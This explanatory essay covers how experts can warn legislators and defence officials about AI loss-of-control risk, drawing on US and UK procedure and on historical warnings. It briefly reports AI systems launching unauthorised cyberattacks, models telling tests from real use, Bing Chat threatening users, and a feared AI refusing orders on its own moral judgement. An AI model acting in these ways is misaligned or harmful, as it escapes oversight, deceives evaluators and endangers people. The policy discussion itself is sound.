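# Communicating unfamiliar technical risks to legislators and defence officials

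## Who decides, and what they need from a technical expert

Risk communication means telling people about a danger so that they can decide what to do about it. It is easiest when the harm has happened before, as with floods, because experts can point to past cases. It is harder when scientists or engineers foresee a harm that has never occurred and want a government to act before it does. Some AI researchers are in that position today. They think future AI systems could escape human control, and they have to persuade people who mostly know little about the technology, including legislators and defence officials. Legislators make laws and approve government spending. Defence officials are the civilians and military officers who assess threats, set requirements or spend money in a defence ministry, an armed service or an intelligence agency.

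Few legislators or defence officials have the time or training to check a technical claim, and hardly any can act on one alone. A member of the US House of Representatives has one vote in 435. A programme manager works within a budget that someone else set. Each has to pass the warning on to other people before anything happens, so an expert needs to know who will receive it next.

### The hazards in question

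In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 independent experts surveyed the dangers of general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, from writing prose to operating a computer. Misuse is the simplest danger to explain. The system does what its user wants, but the user wants to do harm, for example to break into a network or get help with a biological weapon.

In a malfunction, nobody intends harm. The system invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives bad advice, and someone relies on it. Malfunctions matter more in AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions by themselves, because people have less chance to step in before the damage is done.

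Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. The experts class it as a kind of malfunction, but for a government it is very different from ordinary malfunctions because withdrawing the system no longer works. A company can still withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The fear is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks.

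Using evidence published before December 2025, the experts judged that AI systems could not yet pose this risk. Some precursors appeared in 2026. A swarm of roughly 1,000 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack came up repeatedly at a Senate hearing, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (October 2026). By December, the Associated Press was reporting that frontier models had "gone rogue" with unauthorised cyberattacks (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms*, 2026).

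### What makes a risk unfamiliar

Those attacks are evidence about loss of control, but they are not cases of what researchers fear most, which remains a threat without precedent. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but a threat without precedent is a possible harm of a kind that has not yet occurred, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists thinner evidence for dangers from future AI capabilities, drawn from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory, than the solid evidence that already exists for cyberattacks and AI-generated fakes. Decision-makers therefore face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late to act.

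Developers also cannot show a minister which part of an AI model will misbehave, as a dam inspector can show a crack, because they understand the model's inner workings poorly. Testing helps less than an outsider would expect, since models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A clean result may mean that the system is safe or that it recognised the test.

Experts disagree about what kind of technology AI is. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing book for policymakers, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim describe three camps. The first thinks that AI is overhyped and that its present limits will last. The second regards it as a powerful but "normal" technology that firms and bureaucracies will absorb over decades. The third expects systems more capable than people and doubts that anyone could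 control them. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, the first camp will conclude that the worry is overblown, the second that defences will catch up over a couple of decades, and the third that government needs a drastic new regime soon. A legislator who hears all three cannot easily tell which is right, and can find a credentialled witness for whichever answer is convenient.

### How Congress turns a warning into law and money

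A staffer usually hears a warning before the legislator does. Staffers work for a legislator or committee, reading, filtering and drafting on the legislator's behalf, and they have little time. In September 2026, the senior Democrat on one House committee said "it would be a waste" to have staff learn extensively about AI when a new select committee could "do that work for me" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Forty pages of background from an expert would be too much for that office.

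Committee chairs, who come from the majority party, choose the subjects of hearings and usually propose the first draft of a bill. Committees guard their jurisdictions, and AI falls under many of them. Solender found that some members privately resented the select-committee idea because it might take work from existing committees. Party leaders outrank the chairs and control floor time. When the warnings came that September, the House had four sitting days left before the election, and its Speaker planned a narrow bill on data centres.

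A committee that supports a programme may lack the power to fund it, because Congress authorises and funds programmes through separate laws. Saturno (2023) explains this division in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research body. An authorisation sets up or continues a programme and defines what the government may do, but provides no money. An appropriation lets an agency commit funds and make payments from the Treasury. The split goes back to the 1830s, when members complained that policy disputes were delaying funding bills.

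A programme needs an appropriation more than it needs an authorisation. If Congress authorises a programme but never appropriates money for it, the programme has legal standing but nothing to spend. If Congress passes an "unauthorised" appropriation, the agency may generally spend the money, because the requirement to authorise first is only a rule of each chamber. Authorisers still have influence, because a sum named in their law acts as a procedural ceiling on the later appropriation.

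For defence, the authorising law is the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) sets out its yearly path:

- The president sends a budget request to Congress around the first Monday in February, often with proposals for legislation.
- The two Armed Services committees hold hearings with military and civilian leaders, then draft their bills.
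- Subcommittees and then the full committees debate and amend the drafts in sessions called markups. In the Senate these mostly take place behind closed doors.
- Each chamber considers further amendments on the floor, sometimes hundreds of them.
- Negotiators from both chambers settle the differences in a conference report, which nobody can then amend.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 ran to 794 pages and authorised $883.7 billion. Congress had by then passed the Act 64 years in a row, and according to a companion *Defense Primer* (2025), many officials see it as a vehicle for all sorts of policy because it passes so reliably. It is probably the most dependable legislative route in Washington for someone with a warning, but the best chances to influence it come early. Bloomberg Government's *Must-Pass Defense Policy Bill Set for First Votes* (2026) reports that the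 House committee scheduled its 2026 markup for 4 June and the Senate committee for the week after. A member who wants to add an amendment in the House committee must usually bring a waiver letter from the chair of any other committee with jurisdiction over the subject, and has often had to name a cut elsewhere to cover new spending. An AI amendment can easily face both requirements, and a staffer cannot meet either the night before.

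The appropriations bill moves separately from the authorising bill and is often late. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) prepared for its own markup, is dated 15 November, six weeks after that fiscal year began. It provides money with the words "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury", and everything in the authorising bill depends on a sentence like this. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that in fiscal 2025 the armed forces spent the whole year under a continuing resolution for the first time. A continuing resolution is a stopgap that broadly extends the previous year's funding and usually forbids new programmes, so a new safety project may be unable to start even when legislators are convinced it is needed.

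Congress can move faster after a shock. It passes supplemental appropriations during the year, typically for urgent and unforeseen needs such as natural disasters, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Appropriations Process*. This funding is hard to get for a disaster that has not happened.

### Ministers and Parliament in Britain

In the United Kingdom, the government makes most of the decisions. Ministers head the departments, usually sit in Parliament, and introduce most of the bills that become law. Only ministers can propose public spending, and other members of the House of Commons can vote to reduce a request but not to increase it. The Treasury sets departmental budgets in periodic spending reviews, and the Commons then approves annual Estimates, almost always unchanged. Unlike the United States, Britain has no annual defence policy bill to which a backbencher could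 add a clause.

Select committees do a different job from congressional ones. They question ministers and outside witnesses and publish recommendations, to which the government normally replies within about two months. They cannot make law or grant money. But a good report can oblige a department to put its position in writing, and a minister who has to answer for that position in public will want officials to have examined the issue. An expert in London may do best to speak to the department and the committee at about the same time, so that the committee's question and the department's answer concern the same proposal.

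### What a defence ministry does with a warning

Defence officials work through particular kinds of documents. An intelligence analyst writes a threat assessment, a judgement of who might do harm, by what means, and how likely it is. Military staff write requirements, which state what the forces must be able to do. A programme office then buys or builds what is required, to a budget and a schedule, and planners work out who does what in a crisis. A warning that fits none of these forms may interest its readers without anyone becoming responsible for acting on it.

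Loss of control fits badly into the way national security analysts often treat risk, as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Misuse has an obvious adversary, such as a hostile state or a criminal gang, but with loss of control there may be no enemy, only a system that the ministry itself bought. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim, who define threat as "who acts and why", suggest that policymakers ask anyone proposing a measure whether the relevant actor is a person, a team of people and machines, or the AI itself. An expert ought to have that answer ready, because an analyst who hears of no adversary may reasonably conclude that the risk belongs to the safety office or the IT department.

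The table shows how one invented warning moves through the system. The warning is that AI agents doing routine work on a government network might keep running after an operator orders them to stop.

| Recipient | What the warning must become | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | A sentence that voters and colleagues can repeat | "If we can't switch it off, we shouldn't connect it to the power grid." |
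| Staffer | A short memo with draft wording | Two pages, one amendment, the name of the committee responsible |
| Committee chair | A hearing or a clause within the committee's field | A hearing on whether agencies can halt their own AI agents |
| Minister | A decision with an owner and a cost | One department tests stop controls and reports within six months |
| Intelligence analyst | A judgement about actors, means and likelihood | Whether an intruder, or the agents themselves, could disable the stop control |
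| Requirements staff | A need that someone can test | An operator can halt every agent on the network within one minute |
| Programme office | Contract terms, money and dates | The supplier demonstrates the halt before delivery |

The legislator's row looks the least technical but may be the hardest to write. A member has to say the sentence to a hostile interviewer or a bored colleague with no expert in the room. If the sentence is true only with a qualification that the member will forget, somebody will soon catch the member saying something false.

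### What legislators worry about now

Reports from state AI committees are a good record of what American legislators had learned about AI before 2026. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from the 18 committees that had published one. They scored each report from zero to two on how fully it covered the benefits of AI in each of nine areas, and did the same for the risks, so benefits and risks could each score up to 36 points per area. In government services, benefits scored 30 and risks 21, and in health they scored 23 and 17. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture.

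The researchers also compared the risks in the state reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from 65 research documents. Bias and misinformation appeared about equally often in both, but the dangers that preoccupy safety researchers appeared less often in the reports. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones was discussed in 48 per cent of the research documents and none of the reports. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57 per cent of the documents and 16 per cent of the reports, according to the study's table (its text has 13 per cent).

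The researchers acknowledge that some of that gap comes from the method, because the catalogue draws on works chosen for classifying risks, and state task forces have other purposes. The reports also date from 2020 to 2025, before the attacks of 2026. Still, the zero is striking, because a single passing mention would have counted. The committees also tended to consider risks one at a time. If a model was biased, they would recommend assessing that model but not address the institutions around it. This approach makes loss of control easy to overlook, because the argument for that risk depends on several factors combined, such as opaque systems, hurried companies and wide deployment. Many recommendations amounted to more study or another committee. The choice of outside contributors may explain part of the pattern. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 came from industry and three from civic groups.

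Federal legislators were more anxious about AI by the spring of 2026, but their concerns varied widely. On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with executives, academics and policy specialists. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Dave Min's website, lists the members' concerns. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons asked about AI pornography that uses real people's likenesses. Yassamin Ansari raised AI's energy demands and its use in the war with Iran. Eric Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Min feared "a revolution" over the effects on his constituents. Only Eli Crane, a former Navy SEAL, asked the panel outright whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction".

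John McGuire of Virginia feared that an AI system could stop American forces from taking lethal action because the model had reached its own "moral" conclusion. A safety researcher might not expect this worry, but I think it would be a mistake to treat it as a misunderstanding.

McGuire was describing, in a soldier's terms, something close to loss of control: a machine that stops following human direction at the moment when it matters. An expert can start from that description, but should tell him that the obvious remedy, a system that obeys every order, would do nothing about misuse by the person giving the orders.

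The specialists at the table did not agree about the risk of catastrophe either. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, said he did not think AI was "going to kill us". He then urged the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research" because he thought people need to know much more about how the models work.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which brought extinction to the centre of the debate. Solender reported that within days members of Congress were using the warning to argue for quite different measures. Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Ruben Gallego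 proposed the select committee. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) described a broader willingness to regulate but perhaps no quick path to doing so, and *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (eNCA, 2026) reported little agreement on whether to intervene at all.

A legislator can act without settling the largest question. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the Senate hearing on 30 September, said he was unsure about extinction. He was troubled by the run of cyberattacks by AI agents, and by companies that, he said, admit their product is "out of control" and then disclaim responsibility for it. He could make that complaint to any audience. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced a bill to impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents commit hacking offences.

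The audience will change again in 2027, when Democrats take back Congress after the November elections. The Associated Press reports that they want action on AI's worst harms. New committee chairs will decide which hearings to hold, so experts who spent 2026 getting to know the old chairs' staff will need to meet the new chairs' staff.

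## Four earlier warnings and how governments received them

Experts have warned governments of unprecedented dangers before. Physicists warned of an atomic bomb in 1939, a panel of defence specialists of Soviet missiles in 1957, astronomers of asteroid impacts in the 1980s and 1990s, and programmers of the Year 2000 computer problem. The physicists and astronomers waited years for substantial funding. People quickly believed the missile warning, but it was wrong. Governments and companies spent heavily on the Year 2000 problem and little broke, but people still argue about whether so much spending was necessary.

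### Uranium, 1939–1945

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Enrico Fermi, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, thought this a "remote possibility". Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* (1969) that when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi for a number, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was hardly remote "if it means that we may die of it".

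George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, made the first approach to the government in March 1939, when he telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Fermi to meet its representatives. According to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the only outcome was that the Navy expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep it informed. A Navy adviser then telephoned another physicist to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. Szilard asked the same adviser for money in July, and the adviser replied that the Navy had almost no way to support such research.

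Szilard and a fellow Hungarian, Eugene Wigner, next went to Albert Einstein, at first only to ask him to warn Belgium against selling Germany uranium from the Congo. Alexander Sachs, an economist who informally advised President Roosevelt, persuaded them to write to Roosevelt instead and offered to deliver the letter himself. Einstein's letter is dated 2 August 1939, but Sachs did not see the president until 11 October, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy. Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money, but a second conversation, over breakfast, convinced him. He set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one Army officer and one Navy officer.

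The committee met on 21 October. Szilard had planned to ask only for the government's endorsement, which he could then take to private foundations, but the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much money he needed. Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with more experiments. Adamson replied at length that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars. Wigner said that in that case somebody might take a second look at the Army's budget. Adamson then told him that the physicists could have the $2,000.

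The Army and Navy transferred $6,000 in February 1940. Szilard recalled that from the end of June 1939 until that spring, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium. In his memorandum to Briggs, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), Szilard proposed a pile of about 100 tonnes of graphite and admitted that nobody could yet predict whether it would work.

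Money stayed scarce for two more years. According to Szilard, Briggs told a group of scientific advisers in June 1940 that he would dissolve the group after one meeting, because if the government spent half a million dollars on a failure, Congress might investigate and discover that recent immigrants had recommended the spending. Columbia got a $40,000 contract that November. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects worth a total of about $300,000, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million.

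Britain moved faster, largely because of a short paper that the refugee physicists Frisch and Peierls wrote in March 1940. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* described what a uranium bomb would do to a city, explained why shelters would not help, and listed what British intelligence could look for in Germany, such as uranium purchases. Frisch and Peierls asked for secrecy because even a rumour might put a German scientist on the right track (an attention hazard). They also named the main uncertainty, the critical size, or the smallest amount of material that will explode, which they estimated at about a pound. A 1994 note on the memorandum calls this "a surprising slip", explaining that they had overstated threefold a key measure of how readily uranium splits, and so understated the critical mass about thirtyfold. The bomb was still possible, and the mistake did not discredit the rest of the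 memorandum because Frisch and Peierls had said which number might be wrong and which experiment would settle it.

Their paper went to a new group of British scientists, later code-named the MAUD Committee. In July 1941 the committee reported that it had started "with more skepticism than belief" and had become convinced as the work went on (MAUD Committee, 1941). It gave ministers figures they could plan with: about 25 pounds of material per bomb, an explosion equal to 1,800 tons of TNT, a plant costing about £5 million, and enough material for the first bomb by the end of 1943.

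The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in late August 1941 to find out why the Americans had not responded to the British papers, and found that Briggs, in Washington, had locked them in his safe without showing his own committee. *Britain's Early Input* (2014), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, credits Oliphant's lobbying that month with finally pushing the American effort "over the top". That may give him too much credit, because Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, had already received a draft of the British report in July through his London office, as Gosling recounts. Bush had just read two National Academy of Sciences reviews that supported more uranium research but gave no assurance of an early weapon, whereas the British report contained a specific plan from scientists he trusted. He took its findings to Roosevelt on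 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years after Sachs's visit, and in November a third academy review estimated the cost of separating enough uranium at $50–100 million.

Einstein's letter therefore did less than its fame suggests. In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, Katja Grace examined whether Szilard's efforts held lessons for advanced AI. She concluded that the letter alerted Roosevelt and led to the Briggs committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration (MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings). The physicists were also wrong about the threat that drove them, as Germany was little nearer to a bomb in 1945 than when the war began.

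On 11 June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists that included Szilard gave a new warning that using the bomb on Japan without notice would set off a nuclear arms race. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed showing the weapon to the world on a desert or barren island instead. The committee thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

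Franck's group forecast well, but it was asking officials to reverse a recent decision in the middle of a war, against the advice of other eminent physicists. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, the senior group considering the bomb's use, decided on 1 June to attack without warning, ten days before the scientists reported. The committee's scientific panel then advised that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender, and on 21 June the committee agreed with the panel (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*).

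### Asteroids, 1980 to the present

Astronomers had plenty of evidence that large objects hit planets. The Moon is covered in craters, and in 1980 a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez argued that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs. But no asteroid had destroyed a city in recorded history, and defending against one sounded like a film plot, a problem people in the field called the "giggle factor".

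Congress nevertheless asked NASA to study the problem, and a team under the astronomer David Morrison reported in January 1992. Its report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, proposed a network of telescopes to find asteroids at least a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. The network would produce a nearly complete census in about 25 years, instead of the several centuries it would have taken at the rate of discovery then. In a 1994 article, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro supported the plan, which they described as six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, and called the work cheap compared with much else that civilisation does. The network would have cost about $50 million to build, but Congress did not pay for it.

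In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 strike Jupiter, some leaving dark scars as wide as the Earth. Within days a House committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue large near-Earth objects, and a second NASA group drew one up with a suggested five-year budget. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years. It had nearly done so by 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). Most of the searching used existing or converted telescopes and cost a few million dollars a year.

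In 2005 Congress set a much harder target of finding 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for it. For five years NASA's search ran on less than $4 million a year. Dreier (2019) points out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that this was less than headquarters staff spent on travel. By January 2019 NASA had found only about 40 per cent of these objects.

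Spending then rose from $3.7 million in fiscal 2009 to $20.4 million in 2012, $40.5 million in 2014 and $157 million in 2019. Dreier, who heads space policy at the Planetary Society, an advocacy group, notes that the arguments for the search had not changed since 2005. He attributes the increase to other priorities in the administration and Congress. The Obama administration cancelled a return to the Moon and chose an asteroid as a destination for astronauts, so NASA needed to find suitable asteroids. Congress became more interested in a mission to knock an asteroid off course just as the Maryland laboratory that would manage it was running out of planetary missions.

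An actual impact seems to have mattered less. A meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in February 2013 and injured more than a thousand people, but the White House had already decided to request double the search budget. Dreier's evidence is mostly the timing and the reasons NASA gave in its budget requests, so he cannot rule out that the warnings helped. They had at least produced a legal target and a costed plan for NASA to use when the money came. The space telescope that NASA wants for the 140-metre search will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to David, a columnist for Space.com. That is seven years after the deadline for completing the search. Telescope searches also cause brief scares, such as the one over asteroid 2024 YR4 in early 2025, but they can usually also show that a flagged object is not a threat.

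### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile that could reach the United States. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later a panel of scientists, businessmen and former officials gave President Eisenhower a secret study, the Gaither Report. The panel warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, roughly a year's defence budget, with about half for fallout shelters.

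Intelligence agencies were also forecasting a rapid build-up. In December 1957 they judged that the Soviet Union would probably have its first ten or so ICBMs by the middle of 1959 and could have 500 two or three years after that. In September 1961, using photographs from the new Corona spy satellites, they cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union had between four and six, depending on whether one counts the pads at its test range, so even the revised estimate was too high and the original forecast was about a hundred times too large.

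The analysts had seen Soviet missile tests but hardly any deployed missiles, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the leadership made them a priority. Many readers took that figure for a prediction. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this misreading by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. In fact, his first ICBM needed an enormous launch pad and hours of preparation, so he decided to build very few and wait for a better one. The US Air Force, which would get most of the new American missiles, favoured the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy favoured lower ones.

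Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. U-2 spy flights had found no sign of mass deployment of Soviet missiles, but they had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he would not reveal them to defend himself. He sped up some missile programmes, made the bombers less vulnerable to attack on the ground and rejected the proposed shelters. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that no gap existed, yet the administration still asked Congress for more missiles that spring. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Kennedy had other reasons for wanting a larger force, so nobody can say how many of those missiles were due to the false alarm.

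### The Year 2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or reject a valid card. Bob Bemer, a programmer who had helped create a standard code for text, published a warning in 1971, when managers could easily leave the problem to their successors. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, reached a larger audience in 1993 with an article in *Computerworld* headlined "Doomsday 2000". In July 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote to President Clinton, urging him to put someone in charge. Clinton created a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, 23 months before 2000.

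The Y2K warning had advantages that the others lacked. Everyone knew the date of the expected failure, and an engineer could demonstrate it to a sceptical director the same day by setting a computer's clock forward. The repair was tedious but required only ordinary programming. US federal agencies spent more than $8 billion on the problem, and the Commerce Department estimated total American spending at around $100 billion.

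There was no widespread disruption on 1 January 2000, but some systems failed. A Pentagon ground station could not process spy-satellite images for several hours, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary, because countries and small organisations that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the repairs in Britain, maintains that his profession found and fixed faults that would have done serious harm. He and others reply that countries that started late could buy corrected software and copy methods that earlier spenders had paid for.

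Both views may be partly right. The tests proved that the faults existed. Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that the last tens of billions spent achieved little, but it cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because every country used software that others had already fixed.

### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat, wanted to help officials recognise a sound warning in time. In *Warnings* (2017) they call an expert who is right but ignored a Cassandra, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. They studied seven disasters that somebody had foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud, and used them to list the signs of such a warning under four headings.

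- **The warning.** It often describes something that has never happened, or something so large or strange that people find it hard to take in. A response to it exists.
- **The decision-makers.** Nobody clearly owns the problem, other business fills the agenda, or the officials do not understand the subject well enough to judge.
- **The person warning.** A Cassandra is a proven expert who reasons from data, questions received opinion and feels personally responsible for being heard. Some are also hard to like.
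- **The critics.** They want more certainty than the subject allows, have careers or money tied to the current view, or reject the warning without relevant expertise.

Clarke and Eddy call the first obstacle "initial occurrence syndrome", the tendency to dismiss a danger because it has never happened before. They offer the list as a guide to which warnings deserve a closer look, and they apply it to several that were still unresolved in 2017, including Morrison's warning about asteroids and Eliezer Yudkowsky's about AI that people cannot control.

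The table applies the main criteria to the four cases.

| Criterion | Uranium | Asteroids | Missile gap | Year 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precedent | Yes | No city destroyed in recorded history | Yes | Yes |
| Proven experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and consultants selling repairs |
| Data | Laboratory measurements | Craters and orbits | Missile tests, then guesses about output | Failures in tests |
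| Available response | Research, then a bomb | Telescopes | Missiles and shelters | Repairs |
| Resistance | Army officers, cautious administrators | Ridicule, other priorities | A president worried about cost | Managers with nearer deadlines |
| Outcome | Right about the bomb, wrong about Germany | Hazard real, no catastrophe yet | Wrong | Faults real, scale disputed |

Most of the rows do not distinguish the missile gap from the other warnings. The panel included distinguished scientists, its members felt a duty to speak, and the danger had no precedent. Eisenhower was right in 1958, but to a worried member of the panel he must have looked just like the decision-maker in Clarke and Eddy's list, attached to his budget and unwilling to face something new. The criteria also treat a financial or professional interest mainly as a reason to distrust the critics, but in the missile gap the Air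 Force stood to gain from the alarm.

Initial occurrence syndrome describes Colonel Adamson well, but an official cannot use it to judge whether a warning is right, because every false alarm about something new also concerns a thing that has never happened. An expert on loss of control can fairly cite it when asking for a hearing, but not as evidence that the danger is real.

The row on data is more useful if one asks exactly what the experts had measured. Programmers had watched the software fail, and astronomers had craters as evidence. The missile analysts had measured the rocket's range but not the number of rockets, which was the subject of their warning. This test is imperfect, because Frisch and Peierls had not measured their crucial number either, and their estimate was wrong by a factor of thirty. But their first step was to separate a little uranium and measure it, whereas the Gaither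 panel wanted tens of billions of dollars for weapons and shelters while the number of missiles was still a guess. A government that had funded only the uranium measurement, or only the satellites that photographed Soviet launch sites, would have lost little if the warning had proved false.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

The missile gap fits poorly in Clarke and Eddy's list, partly because they began with disasters and looked back for the people who had foreseen them. This is selection bias, because cases chosen by their outcome can't show how often the same signs appear when the outcome is different. Even if all seven Cassandras were stubborn experts whom officials brushed aside, officials also brush aside stubborn experts who are wrong, and few people write books about their predictions.

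An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that officials receive 1,000 warnings of catastrophe, of which 10 are true, and that a checklist fits 9 of the true warnings and 297 (30 per cent) of the 990 false ones. A researcher who studies only the 10 disasters will see that the checklist caught 9 and think it excellent. An official who applies it to all 1,000 warnings will find that 306 fit, of which 9, or about 3 per cent, are true. The checklist is still useful, because a warning that fits it has a 3 per cent chance of being true, compared with 1 per cent for warnings overall. Rabi would probably have thought 3 per cent enough to justify an experiment, but it is a weak basis for a $44 billion programme.

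A list of disasters also leaves out the warnings that worked. If programmers repair the software and nothing breaks, the case looks much like a false alarm, and a historian of catastrophes has no reason to include it. Morrison's survey has the same problem, because its most likely result is a catalogue of asteroids that will miss. Studying only disasters therefore makes the signs look more reliable than they are, because the false alarms are left out. Since the successes are missing too, governments seem less responsive to warnings than they are.

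Four cases cannot correct for this, particularly when they were picked because they are famous. The philosopher Toby Ord studied what the history of the atomic bomb can teach people working on other technologies, and he advises them to treat it as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map (Ord (2022)). A fairer test of Clarke and Eddy's criteria would collect warnings as experts give them, for instance everything witnesses told one congressional committee in a single year, score them before anyone knows the outcomes, and later compare the scores with what happened. Even then, where the government acted, someone would have to judge what would have happened if it hadn't, and the argument over the Year 2000 problem suggests how hard that is.

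## Assembling evidence for a threat without precedent

Experts who want a government to act on the risk of losing control over AI cannot point to past catastrophes. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as arguments about causes, tests of AI models, smaller incidents, the history of other dangerous technologies and the pooled judgement of specialists. Officials can reasonably object to each of these, and experts should know the objections before a briefing.

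According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the evidence dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Nobody can tell ministers how long they can safely wait, because AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its present rate or accelerate sharply.

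### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, arguing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to reject it because they saw little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties.

Some critics of regulation ask for proof of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do without it. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only the information in a library book, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the conversation looks alarming. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand this added risk. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published that year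 by 17 researchers including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, called for research on marginal risk and a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy.

Marginal risk is useful to ask about when the danger is misuse, because researchers can compare people who have an AI model with people who have only a search engine. It is less useful for loss of control. Books and search engines do not act by themselves, so there is no existing risk to subtract, and researchers need to ask how large the total risk is.

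Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of proof can stop a government from collecting the evidence that would meet it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and publish what suits them. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure, and many have taken money from the industry. *A Path* had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that the article did not disclose. *Pitfalls* adds that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades asking for more research to delay regulation.

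The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. By 1965, when a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", other doctors had already counted the deaths of many smokers. Nobody has a comparable count for loss of control. An official also can't tell from the words alone whether a speaker correctly thinks the evidence is thin or is a lobbyist stalling, because both would say much the same thing.

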